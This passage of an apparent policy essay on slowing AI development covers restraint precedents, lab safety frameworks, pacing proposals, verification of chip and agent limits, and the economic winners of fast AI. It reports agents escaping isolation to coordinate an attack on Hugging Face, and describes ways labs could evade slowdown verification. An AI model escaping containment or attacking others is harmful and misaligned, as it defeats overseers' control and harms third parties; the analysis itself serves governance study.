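| A few organisations controlled the supply | Genetic engineering in 1974 | Yes, for advanced chips | Partly, until ideas leak | Partly, because anyone can run open-weight models |
| There was little to gain by continuing | Biological weapons, human cloning | No | No | No |

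Compute shares more of these features than algorithms or agents do. But the main restraint on biological weapons and cloning was probably that few people expected to profit from them, which isn't true of compute, algorithms or agents.

### Which cases make the list

Any list of restrained technologies is a biased sample, because its author starts with the successes. If governments and scientists had tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with 10, a list of those 10 would omit the 90 failures. Successes also tend to involve technologies that people didn't want very much, so apparent restraint may just be lack of interest.

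People who believe that technology is unstoppable also choose their examples selectively, and they have an advantage because the technologies that spread are well known. If a government abandoned a promising idea early, nobody learned what it could have done, so it isn't counted as a case of restraint. To estimate how often restraint succeeds, historians would need a list of serious attempts, chosen without looking at the results, along with how valuable each technology seemed at the time.

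Even a biased list can refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a useful technology. The 1972 agreements are especially relevant because both governments limited missiles they considered vital to their survival. But those weapons already existed in large numbers. There is no good precedent for rivals jointly slowing a technology that was earning tens of billions of dollars a year and that both expected to become far more powerful.

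### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have made their safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell short, whether or not its competitors did the same. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it was ahead of its rivals and the danger was serious.

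One would expect these clauses from companies in a coordination game, where restraint benefits a company only if others join in. But the clauses let a company loosen its rules when a competitor is careless without committing it to slow down when a competitor does. A rival that wanted to propose a mutual slowdown could therefore learn little from them about how the company would respond.

### The call to pace the frontier

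In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was still arguing that others would go ahead regardless, which Zvi Mowshowitz noted with regret in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. On September 12, Amodei changed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the other was an incident at OpenAI in July. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

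Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that labs in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek a deal with other governments, including China's. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown wouldn't let China take the lead, according to The Indian Express. He therefore agreed with part of Aschenbrenner's argument.

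After Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urged a slowdown in AI development, Sam Altman replied that he agreed and would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). However, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

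The Trump administration opposed a slowdown, citing the risk of losing ground to competitors. Other critics wanted to go much further than a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that week, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's idea to slowing down while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when one should stop the car.

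Cooperation also carries a legal risk, because competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. If the suit succeeds, companies may need permission from the government, which says it is in a race, before they can agree on a pace.

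### Accords that leave speed alone

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of checks: controls during training and use, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development or create new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord could still help slow development later, because outside auditors could tell one lab whether another was keeping a promise to slow down.

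Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

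Also in November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web noted that month that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out. So far, none of these documents requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. They may prepare the way for stronger ones, since early talks between the nuclear powers also produced modest results, such as the hotline of 1963.

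### What companies have done

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

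The effect of the waiting period depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one did, a lab that continues at the old pace for the 14 days loses the equivalent of about 2.3 days of work at the new pace. Over a 90-day wait, it would lose 15 days. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. The rule would therefore slow research only slightly now, but more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

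The six-week delay is the clearest change in behaviour so far. The compute behind frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or roughly 20 percent in six weeks, so the delay is noticeable but small. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it was for safety, and Anthropic can use the chips for experiments in the meantime. Its shares rose about 8 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to cost much.

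Most of the money in the AI industry is still going into faster development, although the industry's leaders now talk about slowing down. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might reduce pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't slow research, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Amazon and Google still plan to spend more in 2027, and Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November.

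### Checking a promise to slow down

A stronger agreement would need verification, meaning evidence that each side could accept without having to trust the other. Chips are the easiest place to start because only a few companies make the advanced ones, factories keep records of what they ship, and large data centres need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Governments would still have to count chips very accurately. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would have had only 0.6 percent of the computing power probably in use at the end of 2025. Yet at 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete a training run as large as the largest known ones, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in about five months. Satellite images and public databases are too imprecise to rule out a site of this size, so governments would need to track chips from the factory and inspect sites in person.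 Such a site would, however, draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The same data centre can train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. Large training runs usually keep thousands of chips exchanging data, while a finished model can answer each customer with a small group of chips. Inspectors could look for this difference in network equipment or usage logs, but developers might disguise a training run by splitting it into smaller pieces.

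Algorithms are much harder to check than chips, because an important idea can fit into a few pages of code or one researcher's memory. Inspectors would have to read a lab's research code and question its staff. Unlike a count of chips, this would let inspectors from a rival take the lab's best algorithms home. Governments and companies would resist inspections that gave away the secrets they were competing over. An agreement would probably have to limit chips instead and tighten the limit as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold a year, the hidden site could do the same work with about 11,000 chips after two years. Rendall and colleagues expect that ordinary hardware will be enough in the long run, so a limit on chips would be only a temporary solution.

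For agents, inspectors would mostly need to check how a lab uses them in its own research. To confirm Anthropic's 14-day wait, evaluators inside the company would need logs showing which model handled each internal request, including requests that ran on rented machines. They would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, since a tool that finds bugs in safety experiments can find them in other code too. A lab could even comply with the rule's wording but avoid its intended effect by using the new model's answers to improve an older model, then using the older one for the research. Evaluators with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could catch some of this. They could not do so at a lab that refused to admit them, or at one that ran an open-weight model on its own chips, where inspectors would again have to start by finding the hardware.

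## Who gains from faster AI development

Slower AI development would hurt some groups much more than others. Chip makers earn large profits from the build-out, frontier labs mostly lose money, and many users pay nothing. Some of these gains would continue during a slowdown. A person who writes letters with a free chatbot would still have the chatbot, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if labs stopped trying to outbuild each other.

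### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Both figures were about double those of a year earlier. For every $100 of sales, Nvidia spent about $25 on making its products and kept about $56 as profit after all other costs. Its profit that quarter was larger than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the first nine months of the year, about $56 billion.

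Nvidia's suppliers also gain. The company has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory. These promises equal about six quarters of its current profit, so Nvidia would be in trouble if its customers suddenly stopped ordering.

Cloud companies' gains are harder to measure, because their accounts mix AI with older services. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33 billion, a margin of about 35 percent. But such margins depend on how long the company expects its chips to last. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that bring in $35 billion a year after running costs. If it spreads the purchase over five years, it records a cost of $20 billion and a profit of $15 billion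 a year. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the true yearly cost is about $33 billion and the profit is only about $2 billion.

Rapid progress in chip design can help Nvidia while hurting the companies that own its older chips. Those companies don't seem to have been hurt yet, since rental prices for AI chips rose in early 2026.

### Frontier labs and their investors

OpenAI's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was larger than its revenue, while Anthropic came close to breaking even. Neither company has yet made a lasting profit from AI development, but Anthropic's shareholders have become much richer. Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion in November was more than ten times what investors had put in by the end of June.

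To earn 5 percent a year on that valuation, Anthropic would need annual profits of $75 billion, which is more than its annual revenue would be at the third-quarter pace. Early investors and employees can sell their shares before anyone knows whether the company will reach that level. People who bought shares in November will gain only if it does, or if they can sell to someone who still expects it to.

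### What users would need to be paid

Most chatbot users don't pay, so sales figures miss much of what users gain. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it consumer surplus. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

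The share of people who refuse each amount shows how many value the tools more highly than that. The researchers fitted a curve through these shares. Half of users would accept about $11, which is the median value, but the average value was $124.50 because some people wanted far more. The researchers then multiplied the average by the estimated number of adult users:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

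A survey in July 2026 raised the total to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*.

Most of this value goes to a minority of users. If everyone valued chatbots at the median, the total would be only about $16 billion. Frequency of use was the best predictor of a high valuation, while income had only a weak effect.

The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody lost access, and people who take online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. Twelve percent of respondents refused even $500, but the calculation counts no value above that amount, which could make the total too low. The total could also be too low if losing chatbots for a year is more than 12 times as bad as losing them for a month.

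Another problem is that adding up individual answers may overstate the benefit to society, because each person imagined losing access while everyone else kept it. An office worker might want $200 to give up access partly because colleagues with chatbots would get ahead, and that part of the loss would disappear if nobody had chatbots. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and they valued it more than others did.

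Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users receive most of the benefit, because the consumer surplus is about 12 times the industry's worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which they give as $14.2 billion. The ratio is rough because the revenue figure comes from a forecast made in the middle of that year. Two of the researchers had earlier estimated the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Neither comparison provides much information about business customers, who account for most of Anthropic's revenue.

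The surveys also give some idea of how much users gain from faster AI development. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the yearly surplus rose by $56 billion. Of that increase, $31 billion came from higher value per user, $20 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. From March to July 2026, labs released better models, but value per user fell slightly and all of the growth came from new users. These new users may have lowered the average because they valued chatbots less. Still, existing users don't seem to have gained much from the latest progress.

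These surveys leave out benefits from science and medicine, which many supporters of fast development consider the most important. If AI brought an effective cancer drug a year sooner, the people the drug saved would gain far more than anyone gains from using a chatbot.

Businesses that use AI may keep many of the gains. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France found only limited productivity gains so far. The firms expected larger gains within three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, the benefits will go mainly to their owners, and perhaps their employees, rather than to their customers.

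### Young workers in three countries

Three studies from 2026 compare jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks with jobs in which it could do few. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris used French administrative records of hires and departures (ChannelNews, *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*). Statistics Canada used its labour force survey (HeadTopics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). All three measure changes since about November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

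| Study | Outcome | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, to June 2026 | Employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| Banque de France and HEC Paris, to March 2026 | New permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | −28% | −8% |
| Statistics Canada, to August 2026 | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American result is usually quoted as a 19 percent gap, because 0.89/1.10 is about 0.81. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed 19 percent of those already there. About half of it comes from growth in the other jobs. Such a gap could appear even without an overall loss of work. If each group of jobs employs 100 young people and ten take jobs as nurses instead of programmers, the groups become 90 and 110, which is a gap of 18 percent.

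Overall employment of young people fell by about 2 percent in the American data, while employment in every older group grew. But total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by 4 percent. Experienced workers in exposed jobs showed no gap like the one for young workers.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI caused part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines mainly in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer jobs. But some differences between the groups began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. The gap is larger in the payroll records, which come disproportionately from big firms, than in national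 surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

In France, the hiring gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs shrinks with age, from 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties to 3.8 for those over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Permanent hires of young software developers fell by 42 percent. But a fall in hiring doesn't mean an equal fall in jobs, because the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 percent among young people in exposed jobs. If a firm used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 90, a 28 percent fall in hiring and a 23 percent fall in departures would leave it hiring 72 and losing 69, so it would grow by three people a year instead of ten.

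The French researchers also compared about 600 firms that used AI heavily with the rest of a sample of about 6,000. Since late 2022, hiring of young people had followed a worse trend at the heavy users than at the other firms, but total employment had not fallen significantly in comparison. As Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* points out, the researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the difference in hiring had appeared. Another feature of those firms, such as remote work, might explain both their use of AI and their hiring.

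In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI might replace people, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were the main cause. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, says that American tariffs and changes in immigration make the effect of AI hard to isolate. He also warns against blaming AI for the fall in hiring of programmers, because firms may have hired too many during the pandemic.

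But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have found it harder to get jobs in highly exposed occupations since 2019, while workers in those occupations have continued to leave or lose their jobs at about the same rate as workers elsewhere. This fits the American and French pattern better, although a trend that starts in 2019 can't be entirely due to chatbots. The three studies also use different age groups and definitions of exposure, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

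AI has plausibly caused part of the decline in hiring of young people in the United States and France, but nobody has yet shown how much. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. A better study would follow hiring at similar firms that began using AI at different times and record their AI use as it happened.

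### Labour's share and construction jobs

The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year in which the share is below half since records began in 1929. AI could reduce this share by replacing workers or by raising profits. If workers receive $50 of $100 in income and profits rise by $1 while pay stays the same, their share falls to 49.5 percent although nobody earns less.

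Nvidia's profits alone are large enough to affect labour's share of American income. At the latest rate they would total $261 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of American GDP, though some of that is earned abroad. But labour's share was falling long before generative AI, so the latest drop can't simply be attributed to the technology.

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 American jobs above the earlier trend, Fortune reported in December. It also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count depends on the reasons companies give and leaves out people they never hired. Laid-off office workers also can't easily become electricians, and many building jobs end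 when the data centre opens.

Construction jobs are probably the clearest employment effect of faster AI development. They depend on how quickly companies build, so many would disappear in a slowdown, whereas chatbots would continue to affect office work.

### Countries and smaller developers

Computing power is unevenly distributed. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries shared the rest. Companies owned about 80 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in 2019, which left universities and governments with a much smaller share. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing power, so these shares are approximate.

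A country that hosts data centres doesn't necessarily receive most of the gains. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese lab. Malaysia would get some tax revenue and a few permanent jobs, the owner would get the rent, and the lab would get a better model.

Countries and firms with few chips can still benefit from open-weight models. Epoch AI measures how far these trail the best closed models by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three in an earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

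Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for two particular skills.

| Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Following furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are secret, and labs don't always release their best closed models.

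For many customers, whether a model is good enough for the job matters more than how many months it trails the leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. A software company in Kenya or Brazil could therefore gain a lot from a model that is half a year behind.

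Algorithmic progress that depends on scale favours the developers with the most compute, while falling costs and copying help everyone else. So far these effects have roughly balanced. Leading labs have greatly increased their training compute since 2023, but open-weight models have stayed within months of theirs. This balance is fragile because followers rely partly on copying the leaders' models, which the leaders are trying to prevent, and on companies that spend a lot on training and then release the models for free.

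Copying a model also doesn't provide the chips to run it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, a country without data centres will get the model for free but pay rising prices to run it.

### Whether racing benefits customers

Competition between labs has lowered some prices. OpenAI, for example, cut its prices in the third quarter of 2026. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, because a lab can charge a premium only until a free model is good enough. A lab that spends $3 billion on a model must earn back about $430 million a month if its lead lasts seven months, or $750 million a month if it lasts four.

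However, low prices require competition rather than speed. Labs that all followed the same safety-related limit on development speed could still compete on price and service, as airlines do under common safety rules. Customers would lose if labs also used a slowdown agreement to fix prices, so competition authorities would have good reason to watch such an agreement closely.

Racing also increases what labs spend. In a standard economic model of contests, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With *n* equal competitors and a prize worth *V*, their total spending is

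*V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Two labs competing for a prize of $100 billion would spend $25 billion each, or half the prize's value in total. Five labs would spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total. If the labs spend most of this money on chips, much of the prize's value goes to chip makers, whichever lab wins.

Customers gain from this spending if it leads to better models or more capacity, but while chips and memory are scarce, some of it only raises their price. Nvidia's record profit and OpenAI's record loss in the same quarter suggest that suppliers are currently gaining more from the contest than the labs. Some of OpenAI's loss also benefits its customers, as long as investors keep subsidizing its models.

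### Costs that prices leave out

People who never use AI share the risk of a catastrophe but have no say in how fast labs develop the technology. Even for users, a small increase in risk could outweigh the gains. The average user in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gains about $1,500 a year. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 8,700 would cancel that gain. Racing adds only part of the $1,500, so an even smaller increase in risk would outweigh its benefit. This comparison leaves out future medical benefits, which could justify more risk.

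The spread of capabilities can also cause harm. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could benefit from such a model as easily as a small company could, and neither the developer nor the attacker would pay for the damage. There is no sign yet of a general rise in harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

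A data centre may also harm local residents by raising electricity prices or polluting the air. The developer can compensate them with lower bills or payments to the town, but usually has little reason to offer more than is needed to get a permit.

The decline in hiring could also cause a shortage of skilled workers. A company that replaces beginners with AI saves money immediately and can recruit experienced people from other companies later. If most companies do this, too few people will gain experience. No single company can solve this by training beginners, because competitors can hire them away.
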